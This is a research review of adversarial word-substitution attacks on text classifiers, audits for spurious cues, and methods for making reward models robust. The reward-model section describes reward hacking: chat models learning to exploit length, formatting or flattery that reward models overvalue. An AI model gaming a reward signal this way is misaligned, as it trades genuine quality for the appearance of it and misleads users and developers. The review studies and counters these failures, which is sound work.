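When people judge only the label of an altered text, they often find it unchanged. Jin and colleagues had two people label 100 MR sentences before and after the attack, and the labels agreed 92% of the time. For a different substitution attack, *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that people were 2% less accurate on altered IMDB reviews than on the originals. Enhos and colleagues asked five teachers of English to label 100 film reviews altered by their attack, and on average 95.6 kept their sentiment, though the teachers called the texts "clunky" and "unnatural". In *Double Perturbation* (2021),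 annotators saw the same sentiment after synonym swaps in 85% of original texts, but in only 71% of texts built to be vulnerable.

In the largest check, reported in *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers rated 5,581 texts altered by twelve attacks, including TextFooler. Only about half of the sentiment texts kept their label, compared with 81% of the abusive comments. One attack had changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". The sentiment figure is far below 92%, although it is probably too low because a neutral rating of a positive or negative text counted as a lost label. Without ratings of the unaltered texts, it's also hard to say how many would have failed anyway.

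People judge synonym replacements more harshly when asked about meaning than when asked about labels. Morris and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning of a passage, and the average answer was 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 is "agree". Hauser and colleagues showed people each replaced word with a few words of context. People at least somewhat agreed that the meaning was preserved for 24% of TextFooler's replacements and 13% of PWWS's.

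From these ratings they estimated that 96 to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. The estimate counts an attack as valid only if every replacement is valid. If each replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, two would both be valid about 6% of the time and all of three about 1%. This standard is strict for sentiment, because a review can change its meaning in several places and still be negative. For adversarial training, the share of texts that keep their label matters more, and it seems to be between half and 95%, depending on the attack and the task.

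Text classifiers look much more robust when attacks must follow stricter rules for synonyms. When Morris and colleagues required closer synonyms, closer sentences and correct grammar, people on average agreed that the meaning survived, and TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. At a 10.6% success rate, a classifier with 86% clean accuracy would still be about 77% accurate under attack. Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler's original success rates were also high because it compares each altered sentence with the previous version rather than with the original, so small changes in meaning can accumulate. Correcting this alone cut its success rate on AG News from 85.0% to 25.0%.

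An after-attack accuracy of 5% therefore reflects TextFooler's loose rules as much as BERT's weakness. Strict rules can overstate a model's robustness because they reject some replacements that people would accept. A failed search also doesn't prove that no valid attack exists.

### Defences in 2025 and 2026

The scores above are several years old, but classifiers of this kind are still vulnerable. In 2025, Enhos and colleagues attacked a BERT model trained on film reviews. TextFooler succeeded 99.0% of the time, using 107 queries per text on average. Their own attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with 27 queries, by trying substitutions that had worked before.

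Their defence uses the same record of substitutions in reverse, and it leaves the classifier as it is:

1. Correct the spelling of the incoming text.
2. Look for words that are known to work as substitutes, and make versions of the text in which the likely originals replace them.
3. Classify these versions and the text itself, and take the majority answer. A tie overturns the classifier's first answer.

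This rarely damages ordinary texts, because a substitution that changes the model's prediction seldom does so in reverse. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" can make the model classify a positive review as negative, but replacing "brainy" with "brilliant" doesn't usually make it classify a negative review as positive.

The table compares it with four other defences on IMDB. FreeLB and InfoBERT change the training, with FreeLB adding adversarial noise to word vectors. FGWS replaces rare words with common ones at test time, and RDE checks the text for signs of an attack. The attack columns give F1 scores.

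| Defence | Clean accuracy | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoBERT | 87.3 | 71.7 | 63.1 | 81.0 | 88.3 |
| FreeLB | 89.9 | 77.3 | 72.4 | 88.4 | 92.4 |
| RDE | 88.0 | 88.8 | 92.1 | 93.5 | 95.0 |
| FGWS | 90.2 | 82.3 | 91.3 | 90.6 | 92.0 |
| Reversed substitutions | 91.9 | 88.4 | 92.4 | 97.4 | 95.4 |

The two defences that work through training did worst against PWWS, BERT-Attack and TextFooler. But Enhos and colleagues used texts that the attacks had made earlier, so the attacker could not respond to the defence. This kind of test is easier, and the BERT trained with A2T got 94% right on it, then failed again under a fresh attack. An attacker who knew the record could avoid the substitutions in it. The record also came from a version of TextFooler, which helps to explain the figure of 97.4.

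The defence reversed only 22% of the altered words, compared with 69% for FGWS, but the words it reversed were more often restored to the exact original. Undoing a few influential substitutions is apparently enough to recover the label. Enhos and colleagues tested only positive and negative sentiment in English. They found that the most damaging substitutions differ between types of classifier, so each type may need its own record.

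Hauser and colleagues had tried a related idea in 2021. They made eight copies of each incoming text, replaced words in each copy with random synonyms, and added up the classifier's scores. This brought the success rates of TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack below 5%, but they acknowledged that they too had not attacked the complete system.

*destroR* (2025) applies adversarial training to Bangla and includes attacks that paraphrase whole sentences. A record of single words would help little against these. *RTD-Guard* (2026) tries to detect altered texts by finding the replaced words. *S-GBT* (2026) seeks certified robustness, a proof that no permitted substitution can change the classifier's answer. The proof covers new attacks as well as known ones, but only if they use substitutions on its list. If the list pairs "treat" with "cure", the proof guarantees that swapping them won't change the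 answer, even if the difference matters to the task.

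## Audits that find which words a trained model uses

Augmentation can only correct a reliance that exists. If a classifier already ignores "Kindle", balancing the word across the labels will not improve it. An audit of the trained classifier can check this beforehand, but it has to keep three claims apart:

- "Kindle" goes with a label in the data, because it occurs mostly in negative reviews.
- The predictions follow "Kindle", because the classifier mistakes positive reviews for negative ones more often when they contain the word.
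- The classifier uses "Kindle", because removing the word and nothing else changes its prediction.

A classifier's predictions can correlate with a word it doesn't use. For example, if reviews that mention "Kindle" also tend to contain "download", and the classifier relies only on "download", it will make more mistakes on reviews with "Kindle", but deleting "Kindle" won't change its predictions.

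A correlation in the data may also have little effect on the classifier. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained RoBERTa on SNLI hypotheses without their premises, and it still labelled 70% correctly. They took pairs that this model or a simple word-based one had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premises so that a different label became correct. A classifier that ignored the premise would keep its old answer and be wrong. A RoBERTa trained on whole pairs got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs right, but only 42% of those that changed from "neutral" to "entailment". *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and reports that some models do neglect part of their input, depending on the task and the data.

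### Earlier searches for irrelevant cues

Shortly before their work on antonym swaps, Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a second classifier to sort strongly weighted words into relevant words and cues. People labelled between 113 and 264 words per dataset to train it. The classifier relied mainly on matched sentences, as did their later search for the closest opposite match. For example, "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" matched "it works under the direction of kevin", and both were positive, so "spielberg" probably doesn't decide the label.

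The word classifier had an AUC of 0.66 to 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5. Removing the words it classified as cues raised the sentiment classifier's AUC by up to 0.2 on film-review sentences where a cue pointed to the wrong label, but lowered it by about 0.2 on the larger number of sentences where the cue pointed to the right label.

A linear classifier's weights show directly which words it uses, but BERT's do not. To find irrelevant words that BERT relies on, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, started with the words that received the most attention. They kept words that ranked high on one dataset and low on another, such as film reviews and restaurant reviews. They then replaced each word with synonyms and kept those whose replacement changed accuracy most, reasoning that a synonym of a relevant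 word should work as well as the original.

Crowd workers judged whether the top 50 words determined the sentiment. On SST, the share of irrelevant words rose from 2% after the attention step to 32% after all three steps, so about two thirds of the words on the final list were still relevant. On reviews of kitchen products, every word on the final list was irrelevant. Masking the confirmed cues during training raised a kitchen-review classifier's accuracy on SST from 71.5% to 72.8%, and changed accuracy by about a point or less in five other tests. The comparison between datasets misses any cue that both datasets share.

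### How UNMASK tests for use

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the whole audit and tested the three claims one after another. On MNLI it works as follows:

1. Show GPT-4o 5,000 sentence pairs without their labels, 40 at a time, and ask for surface patterns that the task doesn't require. Each pattern comes with a line of code that returns true or false for any pair.
2. Check and repair the code with a second language model, and merge duplicates. This reduced 625 candidates to 172.
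3. Test whether each pattern goes with a label in 70% of the pairs, and again in the other 30%. Keep the ten patterns that score best on strength of association, coverage and precision.
4. Take pairs where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong, and check whether the classifier predicts that label more often than it does without the pattern.
5. Have GPT-4o rewrite pairs to remove the pattern but keep the correct label. The code confirms the removal, and the second model checks the label. Then measure how far the classifier's probability for the usual label falls.

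Ravuru and Srivastava introduce the method with the word "never", which they say is associated with "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86. Their appendix shows that this ratio is for a list of 21 negation words, including "never", "no" and "don't". At least one of these words appears in the hypothesis of 31.6% of contradictions and, based on the other figures they report, about 14% of other pairs. Dividing the odds for contradictions (0.316/0.684, or about 0.46) by the odds for other pairs (0.14/0.86, or about 0.16) gives the odds ratio. Removing the words lowered BERT's probability for "contradiction" by an average of 7.9 percentage points, so BERT appears to use them.

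| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | Fall for BERT, in points | Use confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | both models |
| Shared words are over half of the shorter sentence | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | 13.2 | both models |
| Shared words are over 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | 11.4 | both models |
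| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | both models |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | 8.6 | both models |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | both models |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | BERT |
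| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | 6.7 | BERT |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | neither |

Of the ten patterns that passed step 4 on both models, the audit confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's predictions therefore followed four patterns whose removal made no clear difference.

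The last row has the highest odds ratio, and Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as a strong correlation that the models don't use. But BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points, almost as much as for negation. With only 27 pairs, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that large, so it doesn't settle whether BERT uses the correlation.

The confirmed patterns are also less certain than the table suggests. A person checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and found five that may have changed the correct label, for instance by replacing "never" with "rarely". The test pairs all started with the pattern's usual label, so an edit that changes the correct label lowers the measured probability even if the classifier labels the pair correctly. If a tenth of the edits did this and BERT's predictions changed to match, the average fall could approach 10 points without any reliance on the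 pattern. RoBERTa's results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, because on the same edits its probability fell by less than 3 points for the three patterns confirmed only for BERT. Control edits that leave the pattern in place would be a better test, but the study reports none.

Incomplete removal has the opposite effect. In one example, the hypothesis was that temples in Nepal may not take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o rewrote this as the temples "cannot" take the form because the style "is unknown". Neither "cannot" nor "unknown" is on the list, so the code counts the negation as removed.

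### No confirmed patterns for sentiment

For BERT classifiers trained on SST and IMDB, the audit again selected ten patterns per dataset, with average odds ratios of about 5. Eight of the IMDB patterns and five of the SST patterns occurred often enough to test. Removing them lowered the probability of the usual label by 0.7 points on IMDB and 0.3 on SST. The audit confirmed none of them. Both experiments used a single training run.

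All twenty patterns consisted mainly of sentiment words, such as "stupid", "crap" and "terrible". Ravuru and Srivastava's main explanation is that such words express what the task measures, so they are not shortcuts. That is true, but it doesn't explain why removing them had so little effect. In the appendix, they go further and describe the words as correlations that the models "have learned to ignore", but it is hard to believe that the models ignore a word like "terrible".

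A better explanation is that the edit has to keep the review negative, so other negative wording must either remain or replace "terrible", and a good classifier will use that wording. IMDB reviews average 231 words, and the verdict usually appears more than once. The test therefore shows that BERT can classify a review correctly without a given sentiment word, but not that it ignores the word when it is present.

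Changes are also hard to see in probabilities near 100%. A fall from 99.9% to 99% is less than one percentage point, but it lowers the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), from 6.9 to 4.6. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) measures reliance on a cue by the change in log-odds, which would be more informative here.

Another experiment by Ravuru and Srivastava indicates that the IMDB classifier did use information tied to these words. When they used a method called LEACE to erase the directions associated with the eight patterns from the network's internal representation, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%.

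Retraining the last layer on reviews balanced for the eight candidate patterns did not help on IMDB, where accuracy went from 92.07% to 91.85%. Accuracy fell from 79.0% to 75.3% on tweets and rose from 87.8% to 89.0% on SST. There was little reason to expect a benefit, because balancing "terrible" across positive and negative reviews teaches a classifier to discount a relevant word. The experiment did not test correcting for a real cue such as "Kindle", because no such cue was among the candidates.

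The selection in step 3 may explain this, because it favours patterns that are common and strongly tied to a label. In sentiment data those are mostly sentiment words, which can fill all ten places. The audit missed at least one feature that other studies had found IMDB classifiers using, the numerical rating in a review. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) reports that a classifier's answer could depend on a rating such as "4/10" even when the rest of the review pointed the other way. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) tested this on 100 reviews containing ratings. Removing the rating changed 9% of the predictions and replacing it with its opposite changed 34%, so a removal test alone would have made the ratings look much less influential.

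UNMASK can also miss cues that are hard to write as a line of code, such as a topic or a style. And it cannot establish that a confirmed pattern is irrelevant, because GPT-4o makes that judgement in step 1. On CivilComments, the collection of real comments from Borkan and colleagues, the pattern with the largest effect was the presence of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are relevant to toxicity. Removing them lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 67 points.

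The null result therefore doesn't show that methods developed on sentiment data had nothing to correct. Better evidence that pre-trained models need little correction on film reviews is that BERT lost only about 5 points on the reviews edited by Kaushik and colleagues' workers, and a large RoBERTa lost less than 2. The methods' gains on sentiment came largely from older networks and linear classifiers, and may not carry over to models that had less of the problem. MNLI and toxicity data, where removing a pattern has a measurable effect on BERT, are more demanding tests of these methods.

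### Retraining only the last layer

Once an audit has found a cue, there is an alternative to adding texts. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call it Deep Feature Reweighting:

1. Train the network as usual.
2. Divide a separate set of examples into groups by label and cue, such as positive reviews with "Kindle", positive reviews without it, and the same for negative reviews.
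3. Cut every group to the size of the smallest.
4. Discard the network's last layer and train a new one on the balanced examples, leaving the other layers unchanged.

The method assumes that the earlier layers have already learned the relevant features and that the last layer weights them badly. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this with a classifier for land birds and water birds, trained on photos whose background matched the bird 95% of the time. Its accuracy on the worst group was 73.8%, but rose to 93.7% on photos with a plain grey background, so it had learned to recognise the birds. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points out that networks sometimes discard useful features before the last layer, and retrains a classifier on features from all layers instead.

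Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that last-layer retraining helps mainly because the groups in the retraining data are balanced. Retraining did not help when the groups were as imbalanced as in the original training data. Label-flipping edits also break the correlation between cue and label, but by writing new texts, whereas retraining selects existing ones.

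UNMASK replaces the hand-labelled groups with its patterns because the code can sort every training text automatically. The table shows results for BERT on CivilComments. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among 16 groups, one for each combination of the two labels and eight identities such as "Muslim" or "female".

| Study | Groups for retraining | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
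|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | No retraining | 55.6 | 92.1 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Labelled by people | 70.1 | 87.2 |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | No retraining | 59.0 | 92.6 |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | Single words most tied to a label | 64.8 | 90.4 |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | Single words, filtered as in step 3 | 68.2 | 90.5 |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | UNMASK's patterns | 71.8 | 91.0 |

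UNMASK's patterns gave slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the 70.1% from hand-labelled groups, though the two studies' baselines differ by over 3 points. Filtered single words gave about 9 of the 13 points gained, so much of the benefit doesn't require a language model to generate patterns. The removal test added little, since dropping the one pattern that failed a stricter version of it raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 71.8%, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs.

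In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, the same remedy failed for BERT on MNLI. Accuracy on the worst of six groups, defined by label and negation, fell from 62.1% to 37.9%, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues had raised it from 65.9% to 74.7%. One possible reason is that Ravuru and Srivastava balanced several patterns at once. Another is that they drew the examples from the original training data, which Kirichenko and colleagues found works much less well than held-out data.

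UNMASK's largest gain on HANS came from a different remedy. HANS tests models on sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, such as "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge." During training, a small model makes a prediction from the patterns alone, and the program combines it with BERT's prediction. BERT then gains little from learning what the patterns already predict. With extra weight on rare combinations of pattern and label, this method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and lowered its accuracy on MNLI by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose 4.1 points from 74.5%.

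### Costs compared with adding texts

The full MNLI audit cost $9.54 in language model fees, about three quarters of it for the removal test. Retraining a last layer takes minutes on one graphics card. Kaushik and colleagues' study with human editors cost more than $10,000, but its edits also served as test data, and language models can now write edits cheaply. A more lasting difference is that retraining needs real examples that go against the cue. If every review with "Kindle" were negative, building the balanced groups would require writing new positive reviews that mention it.

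None of these studies compares retraining with adding texts on the same data. The closest results concern negation in MNLI. Kirichenko and colleagues' retraining raised worst-group accuracy by 8.8 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.7. In Joshi and He's experiments, human edits lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on pairs that contained a negation word but were not contradictions. However, those edits did not target negation, and the training sets were far smaller. When Román Jaimes's edits targeted particular phrases in SNLI, the share of pairs with both versions right rose by 17.5 points and ordinary accuracy fell by 1.0 point. Knowing which cue to target may therefore matter more than choosing between retraining and adding texts.

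Matton and colleagues edit the incoming text without changing the trained model. They make one copy of the text for each value of a known cue, such as the gender of the person in a biography, and average the model's predictions across the copies. They tested this on language models trained to tell attorneys from paralegals, with gender matching occupation 95% of the time in training and the reverse in testing. Averaging with equal weights raised AUC from 0.27 to 0.91 in one training setup and from 0.38 to 0.95 in another, compared with 0.94 and 0.95 for models trained on balanced data. The method requires editing the text and running the model several times for every prediction, and someone must already know the cue.

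## Tests on reward models and chat models

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a score. Developers use the score to steer a chat model in two ways. In best-of-N selection, the chat model writes several answers and a program picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training adjusts the chat model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. If the reward model favors an irrelevant cue such as length, the chat model learns to write long answers, which is called reward hacking.

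The relevant features here are qualities of an answer, such as factual accuracy, that no word list can capture. Most of the methods below use a large language model instead.

### Learning from pairs of answers

The training data usually consists of pairs of answers to the same question, with a label saying which one a person preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability:

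p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Training lowers −log p for the answer the person chose. Suppose the question is how to restart a frozen Kindle. One answer gives the correct fix, which is to hold down the power button, and the other gives a long, neatly formatted list of steps that don't work. If the correct answer scores 2 and the list scores 1, the probability that a person prefers the correct answer is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31.

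Only the difference between the two answers' scores matters, so a feature that both answers share has no effect in a simple additive model. A feature that appears more often in chosen answers gains weight, whether or not it is the reason people chose them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, people chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. A reward model whose only input was formatting would learn to score lists 0.64 higher, because a difference of 0.64 gives a probability of 0.655.

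### Crome's two kinds of pairs

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds pairs that differ in a relevant quality and pairs in which no quality is relevant:

1. Ask a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, which qualities matter in an answer.
2. Have it rewrite an answer to be better or worse in one of these qualities, with as few other changes as possible. Label the better version as preferred. The paper calls this a causal pair.
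3. Attach two answers, either original or rewritten, to an unrelated question and label them a tie. This is a neutral pair.
4. Keep only the new pairs on which a reward model trained on the original data is unsure or wrong.
5. Train a new reward model on the original and added pairs.

For a tie, the loss is the average of −log p for the two possible preferences. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 when they differ by 1 and to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

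Crome's neutral pairs resemble Chen and Ji's no-class examples. Both methods remove the grounds for a decision and train the model not to make one. Crome, however, leaves the text intact and changes only the question. It also has no extra class to which the model could assign probability. Its tie loss acts directly on the difference between two scores, which determines the preference.

Neutral pairs also help with side effects of the rewriting. A clearer version of an answer is often longer, so the causal pair might teach the reward model to favour length as well as clarity. The neutral pair places the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, so the longer answer is not preferred. But a reward model could match the tie label by detecting that both answers are off topic and giving them equally low scores, just as a classifier could detect Chen and Ji's stripped reviews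 by their broken grammar. The reward model could then still favour length in answers that address the question.

The paper's mathematical analysis supports editing one quality at a time. In its idealised model, the error depends mainly on the number of relevant qualities and grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant cues. The analysis assumes that edits are perfect and that changing a quality never changes a cue, but changing a text's clarity can also change its length.

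### Crome's results

The main test was RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The baselines were ordinary training and RRM, an earlier augmentation method that adds comparisons that include answers taken out of their original context. The table shows accuracy for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model. Pairwise models take both answers as input together, while Bradley-Terry models score each answer separately.

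| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, ordinary | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| Pairwise, RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Pairwise, Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
| Bradley-Terry, ordinary | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Bradley-Terry, RRM | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| Bradley-Terry, Crome | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

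The paper reports gains over RRM of up to 5.4 points on average, 13.18 in safety and 7.19 in reasoning. However, its table shows slightly smaller gains of 5.30, 12.44 and 7.12 for the pairwise Gemma-2-9B model.

Crome's average accuracy was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's in all six comparisons, which covered three base models and both designs. About two thirds of the gain came from higher accuracy on safety. Crome was less accurate than RRM on ordinary chat in five of the six comparisons and on hard chat in three, so the benefit is less general than it appears from the averages.

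reWordBench tests whether a reward model still picks the better answer after changes that preserve the meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant code. The pairwise Gemma-2-9B model trained with Crome did best on 21 of 23 such changes, with a gain in overall accuracy of up to 9.1 points. Its accuracy was still 19.8% lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench, compared with a drop of 21.5% for RRM. Crome therefore raised accuracy on altered answers mostly by raising accuracy in general, and only slightly reduced the damage that the changes did.

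In an ablation, training with causal pairs alone did worse than training with any kind of neutral pair added. Neutral pairs that used unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best neutral pairs came from rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one and labelling the two a tie.

Crome depends on the language model that names the qualities and writes the edits. If that model lists "thoroughness" as a quality, its improved answers will tend to be longer, and these longer answers will be labelled as better. When Gemma-3-27B, a weaker open model, replaced Gemini, Crome averaged 85.2% on RewardBench, and its gain over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. On hard chat it scored 68.8%, below RRM's 72.0%. The paper takes the remaining gain as a sign that Crome's strength comes from its causal method rather than from the language model's knowledge. But the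 gain roughly halved, so that knowledge probably matters too. The large improvement in safety may partly reflect what Gemini had already learned about safe answers. Training a reward model on ordinary pairs labelled by Gemini would help to separate the two explanations.

### Penalising biases by name

Unlike Crome's developers, who didn't specify which cues to suppress, Bharadwaj and colleagues chose five in advance: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. To measure the effect of each cue, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to about 100 questions to add more of it, then rewrite the results to remove it, so that both versions in each comparison were GPT-4o rewrites. Three people judged each pair.

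Bharadwaj and colleagues measured skew and miscalibration. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the biased version higher, and it should match the share in which people prefer that version. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model's ranking differs from that of most human judges. Miscalibration in four open reward models was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% for list formatting. People liked lists too, so list formatting is partly relevant by the standard used for words.

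As a remedy, they took training pairs in which neither answer had the bias and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, leaving the preference label unchanged. To limit the change in the mix of training data, they also added ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chat models. They then trained existing reward models further on the combined data.

| Measure | Before | After |
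|---|---|---|
| Average miscalibration | 39.4% | 32.5% |
| Average gap between model and human skew | 20.5 points | 10.0 points |
| Miscalibration, list formatting | 12.6% | 17.3% |
| Miscalibration, flattery | 40.6% | 44.4% |

Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. The correction hardly changed overall accuracy on RewardBench.

The increases for lists and flattery arise because the new pairs, unlike gender swaps, aren't balanced. The bias appears only in rejected answers, so training keeps lowering its weight, even below zero. That helps with vagueness, which the reward models had overvalued. But their preference for lists already matched people's, and they favoured flattery less often than people did, so lowering those weights moved them away from human judgement. With about 100 pairs per bias, increases of 4 or 5 points could also be chance.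 The method requires measuring human preferences first, to determine which biases to correct and by how much.

### Reweighting the original pairs

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edits only to measure how much the reward model relies on a cue. Its rules strip headings and bullet points, shorten padded text, and tone down confident or formulaic phrases. A program applies the rules to the chosen answer and checks that enough of the original remains. For mathematics and code, the edited answer must keep every number.

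During training, the program measures how much each edit changes the score difference between the chosen and rejected answers. Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 higher than the rejected one, but only 0.8 higher once its bullet points are removed. The change is 0.4, so the pair gets a weight of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 in the Bradley-Terry loss. If the edit makes the rejected answer score higher, a further penalty lowers the weight, but never below 0.1. If the chosen answer is already plain, the rules remove nothing and the pair keeps its full weight. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs in which the chosen answer's higher score doesn't depend on its presentation.

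The table compares ordinary Bradley-Terry training with DynaCF on two sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba. Each cell gives accuracy with Bradley-Terry training, then with DynaCF. In the hard part of RM-Bench, surface cues are a poor guide to the better answer.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 91.3, 91.1 | 90.3, 90.4 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 41.3, 50.0 | 49.8, 54.4 |
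| RM-Bench, overall | 69.0, 73.1 | 72.2, 74.2 |
| RewardBench | 83.2, 85.5 | 86.9, 87.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | 63.5, 66.1 | 67.9, 68.0 |

The gains were largest where relying on a shortcut would do the most harm, and accuracy on easy pairs stayed the same. The larger model gained less, and almost nothing on RewardBench 2. The extra scoring made training about 12% more expensive.

The weights need to be updated as the model learns. When Liu and colleagues computed them only once, before training, overall accuracy on RM-Bench was 66.4%, below the 69.0% from ordinary training. An untrained reward model hasn't yet learned any shortcuts, so its reactions to the edits do little to predict which pairs will cause problems later.

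They also tried training on the edited answers as extra preference pairs, in addition to reweighting. The average over the three benchmarks fell from 74.9% with reweighting alone to 74.4% with a small weight on these pairs and 73.8% with a larger one. Ordinary training averaged 71.9%. These results count against adding rule-based edits to a method that already reweights the data, but they don't show how well the edits would work without reweighting. Simple rules may also damage some answers, and training on a damaged answer may teach the model something false, whereas using it as a probe lowers the weight of one pair.

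### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) searches for a reward model's failures much as a synonym attack searches for a classifier's, but it generates whole answers instead of replacing individual words. Its method, REFORM, starts with a language model trained to write good answers. At each step, this model proposes its most likely next words, and REFORM picks one that the reward model scores low, while giving some weight to fluency. The result should be a good answer with a low score. To find bad answers with high scores, REFORM uses another language model, trained on reversed preferences, and picks high-scoring words instead.

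The search covers the 5% of training pairs that the reward model gets right with the most confidence, because earlier work suggested that these pairs influence the model most. A new good answer counts as a failure if it scores below the pair's original bad answer, and a new bad answer counts as one if it scores above the original good answer. Pathmanathan and Huang added these failures to the training data with the correct preference and trained a new reward model from scratch. This made the dataset 10% larger, while RRM makes it eight times as large.

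| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, REFORM |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful-Harmless | 63.28% | 62.69% |
| PKU BeaverTails | 68.75% | 67.01% |

With 512 test pairs per dataset, these drops amount to about 3 and 9 pairs, too few to establish a real loss. To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang had another language model pad the test answers, or capitalise, repeat or misspell harmful words in them. On average, accuracy fell less with REFORM than with RRM or ordinary training, although capitalisation was a slight exception.

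Like adversarial training on synonyms, REFORM assumes that the altered text keeps its label. But a model trained to write good answers may write a bad one when REFORM keeps steering it toward low-scoring words. The reward model's low score would then be correct, and REFORM would train it to score the bad answer highly. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 judged samples of the generated answers, but no person checked the ones used for training. The robustness tests also used fixed kinds of edits. A new search against the retrained reward model would be a harder test, as it was for BERT after training with A2T.

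### Changing the representation instead of the data

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, leave the training pairs alone and add no edits. Their method, CausalRM, splits the network's internal representation of an answer into two parts. Only the first part, meant for relevant features, goes into the score. Four other pressures shape the split:

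- A penalty limits how much information the first part can carry.
- A similar penalty applies to the second part.
- A decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts, so that neither is left empty.
- A second scorer tries to predict people's preferences from the second part, while the rest of the network learns to make it fail.

CausalRM has the advantage that nobody has to name the relevant qualities or the cues, and no language model has to write convincing edits. On pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, it raised accuracy from 67.9% with ordinary training to 70.1%, and from 83.0% to 85.6% on problems from other sources. On dialogue, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 72.3%, and from 59.7% to 62.3% on dialogue from other sources. These are averages over three runs. CausalRM's scores for mathematics solutions also hardly varied with length, while the other reward models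 mostly gave longer solutions lower scores.

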